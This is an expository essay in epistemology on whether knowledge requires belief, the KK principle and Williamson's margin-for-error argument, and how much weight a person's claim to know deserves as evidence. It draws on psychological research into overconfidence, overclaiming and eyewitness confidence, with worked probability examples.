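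Rose and Schaffer treat the professor separately because she has a lasting conflict in her attitudes, not a single belief hidden by panic. They suspect that people ascribed knowledge to her because they disapproved of her. In a morally neutral story, an absent-minded professor thinks it is Saturday but drives to work and teaches her Wednesday class. The share of people ascribing knowledge fell from 76% for the prejudiced professor to 51% for the absent-minded one, while the share ascribing belief rose from 19% to 40%. Moral disapproval may not explain the whole difference, however, because the prejudiced professor affirms the truth but acts against it, whereas the absent-minded one acts on the truth while thinking the opposite. Rose and Schaffer concede that if disapproval does not distort these judgements, the prejudiced professor may be a genuine counterexample.

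Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2012), in *God Knows (But does God Believe?)*, report four further studies and argue that philosophers should stop assuming by default that knowledge requires belief. In one case from these later debates, a student excels in an astronomy class but remains convinced, on religious grounds, that the Sun goes round the Earth. She has stored the information and can use it in an exam, but she rejects it. A defender of the traditional view can say that she knows only what the textbook teaches. The defender cannot say the same of Kate, who has no objection to the date 1603 and only feels unsure of it.

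The two sides disagree mainly about which part of Kate's mind to call belief. They agree that she has the date stored, that it produces her answer, that she does not feel sure of it, and that she knows it. Philosophers who hold that knowledge requires feeling sure therefore have to explain why both sides, and most people surveyed, are wrong about Kate.

### The clairvoyant and the chicken-sexer

Kate also has good grounds for her answer because she studied the date, though she can't recall those grounds during the exam. Laurence BonJour's *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980) describes a man, Norman, who never had any grounds for his belief. Under conditions that usually hold, Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. He has no evidence either way about whether such a power exists or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe,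 correctly, that the President is in New York City.

According to simple reliabilism, which requires only a true belief from a reliable process, Norman knows where the President is. BonJour disagrees because, as an internalist, he thinks whatever justifies a belief must be available to the person who holds it. He argues that it is irrational for Norman to keep the belief, whether or not Norman thinks he is clairvoyant. If Norman does think so, he has no reason to. If he doesn't, he can't explain how he could know where the President is, and from his own point of view it would be an accident if he were right.

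BonJour also supposes that Norman has fairly good ordinary evidence, though not enough for knowledge, that the Attorney General is in Chicago. If Norman had to bet a large sum on either this belief or his belief about where the President is, it seems he should choose the one about the Attorney General. That would be odd if he knew where the President was but not where the Attorney General was.

A reliabilist can accept that the bet would be irrational, because Norman has no idea that his belief about the President is reliable, and a bettor has to go by the odds as they appear to him. An irrational bet would show that Norman lacks knowledge only if knowing something always made it reasonable to act on it, and that principle is disputed. The drawback of this reply is that it allows for knowledge that is unreasonable to act on, when people usually value knowledge partly as something to act on.

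Alvin Goldman, who did much to develop reliabilism, agreed that Norman's belief is unjustified but explained why differently. In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986) he argued that Norman should have reasoned that, if he had such a power, he would probably have noticed signs of it by now. Norman therefore has good reason to doubt his belief, and a reliabilist can add that a reliable process does not justify a belief held despite such a reason. This explanation works if Norman has been clairvoyant for years without noticing, but less well if his power began that morning, because he would have had no chance to notice signs of it. In that case, a reliabilist must either accept that Norman has knowledge or find another fault in his belief.

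People are usually more willing to attribute knowledge to chicken-sexers than to Norman. Hatcheries employ chicken-sexers to separate male chicks from female ones soon after hatching. In the version philosophers tell, they do this quickly and accurately but can't say how. Sometimes they even think they go by sight when they go by smell. Suppose a chicken-sexer picks up a chick, thinks "male", and is right, as she nearly always is. Reliabilists say she knows the chick is male, and many people who hesitate over Norman agree.

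Internalists can agree too, because an experienced sexer normally has a reason for her judgement even if she can't describe the cue. Her trainers have corrected her thousands of times, and she knows that she is now rarely wrong. That record supports her judgement much as a thermometer's record supports its reading. To test whether knowledge requires reasons, we have to imagine a beginner who sorts chicks perfectly but has never found out how well she does. Her case is very like Norman's. Reliabilists will still say that she knows, but internalists will now deny it.

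The chicken-sexer is a weaker example than it first appears, partly because real sexers' skill is less mysterious than philosophers suggest. Sexers usually inspect a small structure in the chick's vent, and Biederman and Shiffrar's *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987) found that novices judged photographs about as well as experts once they had learned what shape to look for. The skill therefore doesn't prove that people can know things with no access to their grounds, though sexers may well use a cue without being able to describe it.

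Forgotten evidence is a harder problem for internalists, because people have forgotten where they learned most of their general knowledge. Goldman's *Internalism Exposed* (1999) describes Sally, who once read in a reliable newspaper that broccoli is good for her health. She still believes it but has forgotten where she learned it. Most people would say she knows it. An internalist can reply that Sally does have a reason, because she seems to remember the fact and has found her memory trustworthy. That reply doesn't work for Beth, because "Canberra" seems like a guess to her. If Beth knows the capital, her knowledge depends on how she came to have the answer and not on any reason she could now give. An internalist who denies that she knows it is relying on a general view about reasons that a reliabilist has no cause to accept.

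### Knowing that one knows

Some philosophers have thought that knowledge is at least open to its owner. H. A. Prichard, in *Knowledge and Perception* (1950), held that a person who knows something either knows that they know it or can find out by reflection, and that nobody need mistake mere belief for knowledge. Carl is trouble for the second half of this, because he merely believes that Sydney is the capital and would sincerely say he knows it. Philosophers now mostly discuss the first half, which they call the KK principle. Writing Kp for "she knows that p", the principle is

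Kp → KKp,

that is, if she knows that p, then she knows that she knows that p. A weaker version says only that she is in a position to know it, meaning that she could know it by reflecting and without further evidence.

Jaakko Hintikka gave the KK principle its modern form in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), an early work of epistemic logic. In his system, a person knows that p if p is true in every situation that is possible as far as they know. The principle then amounts to the rule that if situation B is possible for all someone knows in situation A, and C is possible for all they know in B, then C is possible for all they know in A. Hintikka based the principle on a demanding kind of knowledge rather than on introspection. This knowledge rests on grounds so good that further inquiry would be pointless, and he thought that anyone who could claim to know something in that sense could equally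 claim to know that they knew it.

On the traditional analysis the principle requires a good deal. Segal, in *Knowing That One Knows*, sets out what it requires, following Risto Hilpinen. If knowing p means having a justified true belief that p, then someone who knows that they know p must also

- believe that they believe p,
- have justification for believing that they believe p,
- believe that they have justification for p, and
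- have justification for believing that they have justification for p.

Hilpinen thought that the third of these can fail, because people can have adequate evidence without recognising how good it is. He proposed to save the principle by making that recognition part of knowledge. Segal replies that the principle still fails, because people can also be wrong about what they believe. In Segal's example, Tom has seen his wife Joan, who always votes Republican, react furiously to the suggestion that a Democrat might deserve her vote. He no longer discusses politics with her, though he does with other people. Joan is dogmatic, and Tom behaves exactly like someone who believes she is. But he has deceived himself, and when a friend mentions her dogmatism he protests that she is as open-minded as anyone. Segal concludes that Tom knows Joan is dogmatic, on good evidence, but does not believe that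 he believes it.

One might say instead that Tom has two contradictory beliefs about Joan. Segal accepts that Tom may, but points out that he would still learn something if his friend persuaded him that he had thought her dogmatic all along. The example depends more heavily on inferring Tom's belief from his behaviour, so anyone who follows Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel in requiring consistency for belief may deny that Tom clearly believes Joan is dogmatic.

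Jean is a simpler counterexample for those who think he knows the date, because he is convinced that he doesn't. Kate seems to be one too, since 19 of the 33 people Rose and Schaffer asked said she didn't *think* that she knew the date. A defender can reuse their idea of masking and say that panic also hides Kate's belief that she knows it. But this again doesn't explain Jean, who never believed that he knew the date and wouldn't come to believe it through reflection alone.

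### Williamson's argument from small changes

Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) offers a more general argument that does not involve panic or self-deception. In his example, a woman feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she pays close attention to whether she feels cold. Williamson divides the morning into moments a millisecond apart, t₀ (dawn), t₁, t₂ and so on to tₙ (noon). She can't feel any difference between one moment and the next.

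Suppose that whenever she feels cold, she knows that she does. Williamson calls a condition of this kind luminous, meaning that whoever is in it is in a position to know that they are. He argues that feeling cold can't be luminous, because knowledge needs a margin for error. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, then she must still feel cold a millisecond later. He supports this in three stages:

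1. If she knows at tᵢ that she feels cold, she is confident that she does, and her confidence is reliable.
2. At tᵢ₊₁ she is almost as confident, on almost the same basis, because she can't detect the change.
3. If she no longer felt cold at tᵢ₊₁, that confidence would be misplaced. Her confidence at tᵢ would then have been too close to error to be reliable.

Together, the two claims lead to a contradiction. She feels cold at t₀, so by luminosity she knows at t₀ that she feels cold. By the margin for error, she then feels cold at t₁. By luminosity she knows this at t₁, so she feels cold at t₂. Repeating these steps implies that she still feels cold at noon, when in fact she feels hot. Williamson keeps the margin for error and concludes that at some moment she feels cold without being in a position to know it.

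To get an argument against the KK principle, replace *feeling cold* with *knowing that she feels cold*:

1. At t₀ she knows that she feels cold.
2. At tₙ she does not know it, because it is no longer true.
3. KK: if she knows it at tᵢ, then at tᵢ she knows that she knows it.
4. Margin for error: if she knows at tᵢ that she knows it, then she still knows it at tᵢ₊₁.

Steps 3 and 4 imply that if she knows it at one moment, she knows it at the next. So she would still know it at noon, which contradicts step 2. The same reasoning works for any knowledge that fades gradually enough, such as Beth's memory of her geography lesson. In Hintikka's terms, each moment is possible for all she knows at the moment before, but noon is not possible for all she knows at dawn, so his rule about possibilities fails.

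The argument resembles the puzzle of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to leave something that is not a heap, yet one can remove the whole heap that way. That puzzle depends on "heap" being vague. Williamson replies that his premise rests on people's limited ability to tell neighbouring states apart, not on vagueness in "feels cold", since giving the phrase an exact boundary would not make the woman any better at detecting it.

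He also gives a version about ordinary perception. Mr Magoo looks at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall. He knows that he can't judge its height to the inch, so he also knows that if the tree were one inch tall, he would not know that it was not zero inches tall, and likewise for each pair of successive heights. He does know that it is not zero inches tall. By KK, he knows that he knows this, so he can deduce that it is not one inch tall. Repeating the deduction rules out two inches, and eventually 666, the tree's actual height. This version assumes that people know whatever they correctly deduce from what they know, and that Magoo knows his own limits at every height, so a defender of KK has more premises to question.

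### Replies to the argument

The argument about the morning is valid, and almost nobody disputes the woman's state at the start or end of that morning. Anyone who accepts the KK principle must therefore say that the margin for error fails at some moment. Defenders of the principle differ mainly in why they think the margin fails.

Selim Berker's *Luminosity Regained* (2008) attacks the support for the first margin premise, the one about feelings. Williamson treats the feeling and the judgement about it as separate things, so that one might occur without the other. But feeling cold may partly consist in being disposed to judge, on reflection, that one feels cold. If so, the feeling and the judgement could stop at the same moment, and her judgement just before that would not have been close to error. Berker argues that Williamson has to rule out such a link, but does not claim to have shown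 that it exists. This reply is less help to the KK principle, because knowledge usually depends on the outside world as well as on the mind. Carl, who judges that he knows, shows how far such a judgement can diverge from the knowledge itself.

Daniel Greco, in *Could KK Be OK?* (2014), defends KK with a different theory of knowledge. Roughly, a person knows that p if they are in a state that would not occur under normal conditions unless p were true. Suppose a thermometer is never more than one degree out under normal conditions, and it now reads 20. The reading carries the information that the temperature is between 19 and 21, even if the temperature is exactly 21. If it were slightly higher, the thermometer would have to be working abnormally to read 20. On such a theory, people can know things right up to the edge of the normal range, with no margin beyond it. KK follows if what counts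 as normal is the same in every normal situation. Critics can question that assumption, since conditions may become abnormal by small degrees.

In *Transparency and the KK Principle* (2018), Nilanjan Das and Bernhard Salow argue that people find out what they know by thinking about the subject, not by inspecting their own minds. When Ana is asked whether she knows the capital of Australia, she thinks about Australia, concludes that the capital is Canberra, and on that basis judges that she knows it. She needs no theory of how reliable her memory is. This answers a common objection, that a reliabilist must reject KK because people seldom have reliable beliefs about their own reliability. To answer Williamson's argument as well, Das and Salow have to deny that wrongly judging "I know" just after the knowledge is lost undermines the correct judgement made a moment earlier.

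Kevin Dorst's *Abominable KK Failures* (2019) argues for KK, the principle that someone who knows something can know that they know it, from a consequence its critics would have to accept. Suppose someone knows that it is raining but can't know that they know it. Then, for all they know, they don't know that it is raining. But because they do know it, it is raining in every situation compatible with what they know, including those in which they don't know it. They should therefore be able to know, and to say, "If I don't know that it's raining, it's raining." Nobody would say this, and a defender of KK can explain why, because if KK is true, nobody ever has the knowledge that would support it. A critic can reply that such conditionals are true but too odd to assert, but Dorst argues that the available explanations of the oddity fail. He doesn't have to identify the fault in Williamson's margin-for-error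 premise, though if he is right, the premise must fail somewhere.

### What introspection could settle

On Prichard's view, reflection can reveal both knowledge and its absence. Other defenders of KK claim only that people who know something can also know that they know it. If they are right, Ana, who knows that Canberra is the capital, can know that she knows it. Carl can reflect in the same way about Sydney and conclude, just as confidently, that he knows it is the capital. The principle gives him no way to discover that he doesn't know.

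An internalist such as BonJour can say that a person can tell by reflection whether they have good reasons for a belief. That doesn't show that they know, because good reasons can support a belief that is false, or one that is true only by luck, as in Gettier's story about the coins. On simple reliabilism, a person can't even tell by introspection whether the belief is justified, because they can't introspect how often the process that produced it leads to the truth. They would need evidence of how accurate they have been in the past. Williamson accepts that people often know that they know, but he thinks that in some cases near the boundary between knowing and not knowing, a person who knows something can't know that they know it, however carefully they attend.

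Lacking the feeling of knowing would show that a person does not know only if knowledge required that feeling. Ayer held that knowing requires being sure, so on his view Beth could conclude from her doubt that she does not know the capital. On the view Radford shares with his recent critics, her doubt shows only how the answer seems to her now, and she may still know the capital.

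## What a person's claim to know is worth as evidence

Ana says "I know it's Canberra", and Carl says "I know it's Sydney" in the same tone. Someone who has never learned Australia's capital hears two sincere claims and can't tell from the words alone which to believe. How much weight either claim deserves depends on what a speaker does by saying "I know" and on how often people who say it are right.

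### Giving one's word

In *Other Minds* (1946), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin compared "I know" with "I promise". A person who promises announces a firm intention and also binds themselves to someone else, who may now rely on them. Similarly, Austin thought, a person who says "I know" gives others their word that something is true. He denied that "I know" reports a state of mind one step above being quite sure, because nothing on that scale is higher than being quite sure.

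If Carl says only that he is sure, he is describing his own confidence, and a friend can accept or ignore what he says. Saying that he knows entitles her to rely on him, to tell other people that she knows it too, and to blame him if he is wrong. She is also entitled to ask whether he is in a position to know. Ana can answer that she has lived in Canberra, but Carl can only repeat how sure he is.

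The comparison also explains why "I know it's Canberra, but I may be wrong" sounds as bad as "I promise I'll come, but I may not". Austin thought that people may say they know even though everyone makes mistakes, unless there is a concrete reason to suspect a mistake in the case at hand. He therefore thought that people are often right to *say* they know even when they later turn out to be mistaken.

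Austin considered the objection that someone who breaks a promise did still promise, whereas someone who turns out to be wrong did not know. He replied that the contrast is more apparent than real, since in both cases the complaint is that the speaker said the words and then let the listener down. He added that a person who could never have kept a promise did not, in one sense, make one. His reply is only partly convincing, because a promise made in good faith and broken by bad luck is still a promise, but Carl's good faith does not turn his belief about Sydney into knowledge.

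In *On Certainty*, notes from the end of his life that his editors published in 1969, Ludwig Wittgenstein considered what "I know" tells a listener. The phrase seems to guarantee the fact, he wrote, because people forget the expression "I thought I knew". If Carl *knows* that Sydney is the capital, then it is, but this doesn't follow from his *saying* that he knows, even if he isn't lying. Someone still has to establish objectively whether he knows. In a remark quoted in EBSCO's *On Certainty by Ludwig Wittgenstein*, Wittgenstein adds that even the most trustworthy man's assurance shows only that he believes he knows.

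Austin and Wittgenstein can both be right, because a friend may be entitled to rely on Carl, and to blame him if he is wrong, even though Carl's words did not prove anything. But words can be good evidence without being proof, and neither philosopher explains how to measure how good that evidence is.

### How far a claim should move a listener

A likelihood ratio provides such a measure. It compares how often people say "I know" when they do know with how often they say it when they don't:

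likelihood ratio = P(claims to know, given that they know) / P(claims to know, given that they don't).

A claim to know multiplies the odds that the person knows by the share of people who claim to know among those who do, divided by the share among those who don't. Suppose half of a class of 100 pupils know the answer to a question. Of the 50 who know it, 90% say so, which makes 45 claims. Of the 50 who don't, 30% also say they know it, which makes 15. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so a claim raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:1. Of the 60 pupils who claim to know, 45 do, so a claim raises the probability that a pupil knows from 0.5 to 0.75.

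On a deceptive question, the misleading answer comes to mind so easily that people who get it wrong may feel as sure as those who get it right. If both groups claim to know equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a person's claim to know doesn't change the probability that their answer is right.

| Question | Share who know | Knowers who claim | Others who claim | Ratio | Probability after a claim |
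|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 90% | 30% | 3 | 0.75 |
| Deceptive | 50% | 90% | 90% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Obscure | 10% | 90% | 30% | 3 | 0.25 |

The last row shows that a person's claim to know a fact can be good evidence and still probably be false. When few people know the fact, false claims to know it may outnumber true ones.

Not claiming to know is also evidence. On the ordinary question, 5 of the knowers (Beth would be one) and 35 of the others make no claim, so a pupil who is silent has only a 12.5% chance of knowing. Silence is stronger evidence than a claim here, because it shifts the odds by a factor of seven.

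These figures are invented. The real ratio varies with the speaker, the question and what the speaker stands to gain, and psychologists have measured several of the things that go into it. They score answers as right or wrong but seldom test whether a right answer also meets a philosopher's conditions for knowledge.

### When people say they are certain

In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how often people are wrong when they say they are certain. They asked general-knowledge questions in several formats. In one, people decided, for example, whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, then gave the probability that they were right. Answers given a probability of 1.00 were wrong about 20% of the time. People were willing to stake money on these judgements, which showed that they meant them.

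That is a serious failure of calibration, but the claims are still evidence. Suppose a person gets 60% of all their answers right and 80% of the ones they call certain. Their certainty then raises the odds of a right answer from 1.5:1 to 4:1, a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. A listener who has seen the person's record can use that ratio, but one who takes "certain" to mean 100% will be badly misled.

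The choice of questions may explain much of the overconfidence. Gigerenzer and his colleagues argued in 1991 that people use clues that are usually reliable (a city with a well-known football team is probably large, for example), and that quiz writers favour questions where those clues fail. When they gave students a typical set of general-knowledge questions, mean confidence exceeded the share of right answers by about 14 percentage points. The gap was less than one point when they drew German cities at random and asked which of each pair had more inhabitants. Students' estimates of how many questions in a block they had answered correctly were about right or too low.

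Random sampling of questions does not always remove overconfidence. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky (1992) had people compare randomly chosen American states and still found it, especially on matters such as voting rates, where people did little better than chance. People generally become more overconfident as questions get harder, and they tend to be underconfident on very easy ones. A listener should therefore discount "I'm certain" most heavily on questions that few people would be expected to answer correctly.

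### Claims to know what does not exist

When someone says they know a real fact, a listener often can't tell whether they are exaggerating. Researchers can detect exaggeration by asking about things that don't exist. Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, gave 137 students at a Canadian university a list of 150 items (names, events, books, scientific terms and products), 30 of which were made up. Students rated their familiarity with each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well").

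If any rating above zero counts as a claim, the students claimed 44% of the real items and 25% of the invented ones. A claim therefore raises the odds that an item is real by a factor of only 0.44 / 0.25, or about 1.8. If students claimed every real item they had met, and claimed the other real items as often as they claimed invented ones, then they had met about 25% of the real items, and about 58% of their claims about real items were about ones they had met. But a rating of 1 is a very weak claim, and a rating of "I know it very well" might have been better evidence.

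The students differed in how readily they claimed knowledge. In a preliminary study of 44 students, those who overclaimed in one subject tended to do so in others, and their scores correlated 0.80 with their scores eight weeks later. Paulhus and colleagues treat this readiness to claim knowledge as a form of self-enhancement. In the main study, it correlated with narcissism and with a scale measuring exaggeration that people sincerely believe, but not significantly with a scale measuring deliberate efforts to impress, so most of the students probably weren't lying. The link with personality is less certain, because *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* reports no relation with a group of traits that includes narcissism. The paper also reports a medium-sized correlation between overclaiming and confidence, and suggests that a mistaken feeling of knowledge could produce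 both.

Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning tested where that feeling might come from in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015). They asked 100 people how much they knew about personal finance in general, and then how well they knew 15 financial terms. Three, "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit", were invented, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*. People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew.

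That is only a correlation, so the researchers also tried to change how much people felt they knew. They gave some people an easy quiz about famous American cities, some a hard quiz about obscure places, and others no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz thought they knew more about American geography, and claimed to know more places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. People apparently judge whether they know a particular thing partly by how much they think they know about the subject. This resembles the effect of a familiar question on the feeling of knowing, except that here a whole subject feels familiar.

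Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, separate real expertise from the belief that one has it. They found that people who knew more about a subject overclaimed less, while people who thought they knew more overclaimed more. Expertise itself is therefore no reason to trust someone's claims less. *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue* reports a related pattern in people's predictions of what they will remember. People recalled more facts about the topics they rated as better known, but their predictions rose faster than their recall, so they were most overconfident about the topics they thought they knew best. Warning them against relying on familiarity made no difference. A person's claim about a subject they think they know well is thus more likely to be true than their claim about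 an unfamiliar one, though probably by less than they think.

### Claims to understand

Everyday claims to know often go beyond single facts to how something works, such as a zip or a lock. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested such claims in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). In their first study, graduate students at Yale rated how well they understood a long list of devices and other things. They then wrote detailed, step-by-step explanations of a few of the devices and rated their understanding again, this time lower. Trying to explain the devices had shown the students that they knew less about them than they had thought. Rozenblit and Keil call this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

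They found much less of this when people rated their knowledge of capital cities, procedures such as baking a cake, or the plots of films. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, likewise describe adults as much more accurate about facts and procedures than about explanations. One reason may be that people asked for a capital either come up with a name or don't, so they easily notice a gap in their knowledge. It is harder to tell whether an explanation is complete. A person can picture the key and the keyhole, know what turning the key does, and never notice that they can't say what happens in between.

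A fall in ratings doesn't directly measure knowledge, because some of the students may have understood more than they managed to write down and then rated their knowledge too low. But the contrast with capitals makes it unlikely that being put on the spot explains the whole fall. "I know what the capital is" is therefore usually better evidence of knowledge than "I know how it works", although Carl's case shows that it can mislead too.

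### Eyewitnesses

Courts have to decide how much weight to give a witness who says "I'm certain that's him". For decades many psychologists taught that a witness's confidence says little about accuracy. John Wixted and Gary Wells challenged this in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (2017). They argued that confidence is highly informative if the police test the witness's memory properly and record the witness's confidence then and there. They set five conditions for the lineup:

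- It contains only one suspect, and the others are people known to be innocent.
- The suspect does not stand out.
- The officer warns the witness that the culprit may not be present.
- The officer running the lineup does not know who the suspect is.
- The officer records the witness's confidence at the moment of identification.

Wixted and Wells pooled laboratory experiments that roughly met these conditions and found that witnesses who picked the suspect with high confidence were right about 97% of the time. Those who did so with low confidence were far less accurate.

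By the time of a trial, however, a witness's confidence may owe more to what others have said than to the face they saw. Brandon Garrett studied the trials of people whom DNA tests later cleared, and in 57% of the 161 cases with a mistaken eyewitness, the witness said in court that they had been unsure at first. In a 1998 study, Wells and Amy Bradfield asked people to identify a gunman from photographs that did not include him, and told some of them afterwards, "Good, you identified the suspect." These people later remembered being much more certain when they chose than people who had been told nothing.

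Critics accept much of this but question how much it helps in an actual case. James Sauer, Matthew Palmer and Neil Brewer (2019) warn against using an average from many witnesses to judge one identification. Shari Berkowitz and her colleagues, in *Convicting with Confidence?*, object that real lineups often fail to meet the conditions. Wixted and Wells also suggested that a poor view of the crime matters little once a witness is highly confident, since people with a poor view are seldom so confident. But experiments by Giacona, Lampinen and Anastasi (2021) indicate that when several circumstances make identification harder at once, even highly confident identifications become less accurate.

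The 97% also depends on how often the suspect is guilty. In the typical experiment the culprit is in half of the lineups, so the prior odds are even and the likelihood ratio is 0.97 / 0.03, or about 32. If the police put people in lineups on weak evidence and only one suspect in five is guilty, the same ratio gives odds of about 8:1, a probability of 89%. About one in nine of these highly confident identifications would then be wrong, and neither the witness nor a jury that hears only the witness would have any way of knowing this.

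### Reports of how one reached an answer

A listener who doubts a claim usually asks, "How do you know?" The answer can be useful, especially if it mentions something the listener can check, such as Ana's years in Canberra. But people often reply by explaining what led them to their answer, and Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that such explanations are much less trustworthy than they seem.

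In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers preferred those further to the right, and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the experimenters asked why, the shoppers talked about the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

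In another study, students memorised pairs of words, some of them chosen to influence a later answer. For example, students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had thought of Tide, students said that it was the best-known brand, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

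Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their answers by working out what would plausibly have caused them. When they described some of their experiments to people who had not taken part, those people's guesses about the causes closely matched the participants' own reports. A participant's explanation can still be right, when the plausible cause is the real one, but a listener then learns little from it that they could not have guessed.

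Some of these experiments tested participants unfairly. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that the experimenters learned what had influenced people by comparing groups, which no individual participant could do. A student who had learned "ocean–moon" and said "Tide" might have said it anyway. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) argued that people report their thoughts more accurately if they speak aloud while solving a problem than if they explain their actions afterwards.

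These objections limit the conclusion to explanations given after the fact, which are the kind people usually give for an answer from memory. But Carl can report how sure he feels without knowing what made him sure. If, as Koriat suggested, people are surer of right answers because these come to mind more easily, their confidence can be a guide to accuracy even when they don't realise that they are responding to ease.

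Reports of confidence can be wrong too. Austin pointed out that even saying how something tastes or looks to us involves recognising and classifying it, and that we can hesitate or make mistakes in doing so. An explanation of how someone got an answer also makes a claim about causes, which can be false even when the speaker describes every feeling correctly. A confident explanation should therefore add little to a listener's trust unless some of it can be verified.

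### When a claim is informative

Feedback seems to reduce overconfidence. Scott Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, cites evidence that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and American weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence. All of them soon find out whether they were right. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain too often will see that more than a tenth of those days stay dry. Most people never find out whether most of what they claim to know is true, and Carl may have been telling people about Sydney for years without anyone correcting him. Feedback may not be the whole explanation, since these experts also make the same kind of judgement repeatedly and have chosen work that suits them.

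What the speaker stands to gain also matters. Paulhus and colleagues gave 239 students a shorter version of their list and told some of them that certain items did not exist. Students who noticed the warning claimed less, though the more narcissistic ones still claimed more than the rest. The more narcissistic students were also more likely to say afterwards that they had seen the warning, whether or not they had received one. In another experiment, 76 students filled in one version honestly and a second to make the best possible impression. They overclaimed considerably more on the second, although all of them knew about the invented items. So "I know that" is weaker evidence in a job interview than in a conversation where the speaker loses nothing by saying "I don't know."

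A person's claim to know is therefore most reliable when the question is specific and ordinary, and when the person has often found out whether they were right about such things, has no reason to impress, and answers before hearing what anyone else thinks. A listener who can test the person's knowledge directly does not need to rely on the claim.

Hearing the same claim from several people helps only if they came to it separately. If each claim to know has a likelihood ratio of 3, two independent claims would multiply the odds by 9 and raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.9. But Austin observed that the right to say "I know" can pass from one speaker to another. If Carl's friend says she knows that Sydney is the capital because Carl told her, her claim adds nothing to his. People can also make the same mistake without talking to each other. Someone who asks ten strangers to name Australia's capital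 may hear a confident "Sydney" from most of them, because the same famous city came to mind.

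## How knowledge can be shown to someone else

Suppose Ana wants to convince Carl's friend that she knows the capital of Australia. She can say that she knows it, but Carl can say the same about Sydney. A sceptic could argue that nothing else she does will prove it either:

1. Other people can observe only Ana's performance, meaning what she says and does.
2. Luck or copying could produce any finite performance.
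3. Nobody can tell whether her answers are right without some access to the truth that doesn't depend on her.
4. If she gives a reason for her answer, people can ask how she knows that, and so on until she has no reasons left.
5. Therefore Ana can't prove to anyone that she knows the capital.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) traces the worry about recognizing experts to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

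The conclusion is true if a proof has to exclude every other possibility, as a proof in mathematics does. But hardly any claim about the world meets that standard, including the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Schools and courts need to know whether evidence can make it very probable that somebody knows something, and the argument doesn't rule that out.

Proving a fact also differs from proving that one knows it. Ana could open an atlas and show the friend that Canberra is the capital, but Carl could do the same, so this wouldn't show that she already knew it. Feige, Fiat and Shamir (1987), in *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity*, describe a method that lets people prove they know a secret without revealing it. To illustrate the idea, they imagine a mathematician who convinces a sceptic that he has settled Fermat's last theorem, then an open problem, without revealing whether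 he found a proof or a counterexample, though they admit that the example is technically inaccurate.

Observers can also look at how Ana came by her answer. Goldman describes two eyewitnesses who contradict each other. A juror who didn't see the crime can still find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. In another example, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed and listen to someone naming the make and colour of each passing car. You have some reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is blindfolded. Similarly, a school record showing that Beth's class studied Australia makes it more likely that her "Canberra" came from memory.

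### Ruling out luck

Luck could produce any number of right answers, but the probability that it did falls quickly. Suppose an examiner thinks there is an even chance that a pupil knows the answer to a question with four options. A pupil who knows it always answers correctly, and one who doesn't picks an option at random. After one correct answer, the probability that the pupil knows it is

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8.

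The right answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.25 = 4, so it moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:1.

That result depends on each of the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.80 |
| Only one pupil in ten knows the answer | 4 | 0.31 |
| Pupils who know it get it right 90% of the time | 3.6 | 0.78 |
| Other pupils can rule out two options | 2 | 0.67 |
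| Only 10% of the other pupils choose the right option | 10 | 0.91 |

The last row might describe a deceptive question, such as the one about Australia, if most pupils who don't know the answer choose Sydney. A correct answer to such a question is better evidence of knowledge, but a pupil's feeling of knowing is worse evidence.

More questions make luck a much less plausible explanation. Someone who guesses at random on ten such questions gets 2.5 right on average. The chance of getting at least eight right is the sum of the chances of exactly eight, nine and ten:

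(45 × 3² + 10 × 3 + 1) / 4¹⁰ = 436 / 1,048,576,

or about 4 in 10,000. The 45 and the 10 count the ways of choosing which two questions, or which one, the guesser gets wrong, and each wrong answer has three possibilities.

The probability that a guesser scores at least eight differs from the probability that a pupil with such a score was guessing, which also depends on how many pupils guess. Suppose 99 pupils in 100 guess at random, and the other knows the subject well enough to score at least eight 90% of the time. A pupil who scores at least eight would still be about 96% likely to know the subject. But if an examiner tests 10,000 guessers and looks only at the best papers, she should expect to find about four with scores that high.

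Pupils usually have partial knowledge. A pupil who can rule out two options on every question, and guesses between the others, has a 5.5% chance of scoring at least eight. That is over a hundred times the chance for a pure guesser, so a score of eight is strong evidence against pure guessing but much weaker evidence that the pupil knows eight of the answers.

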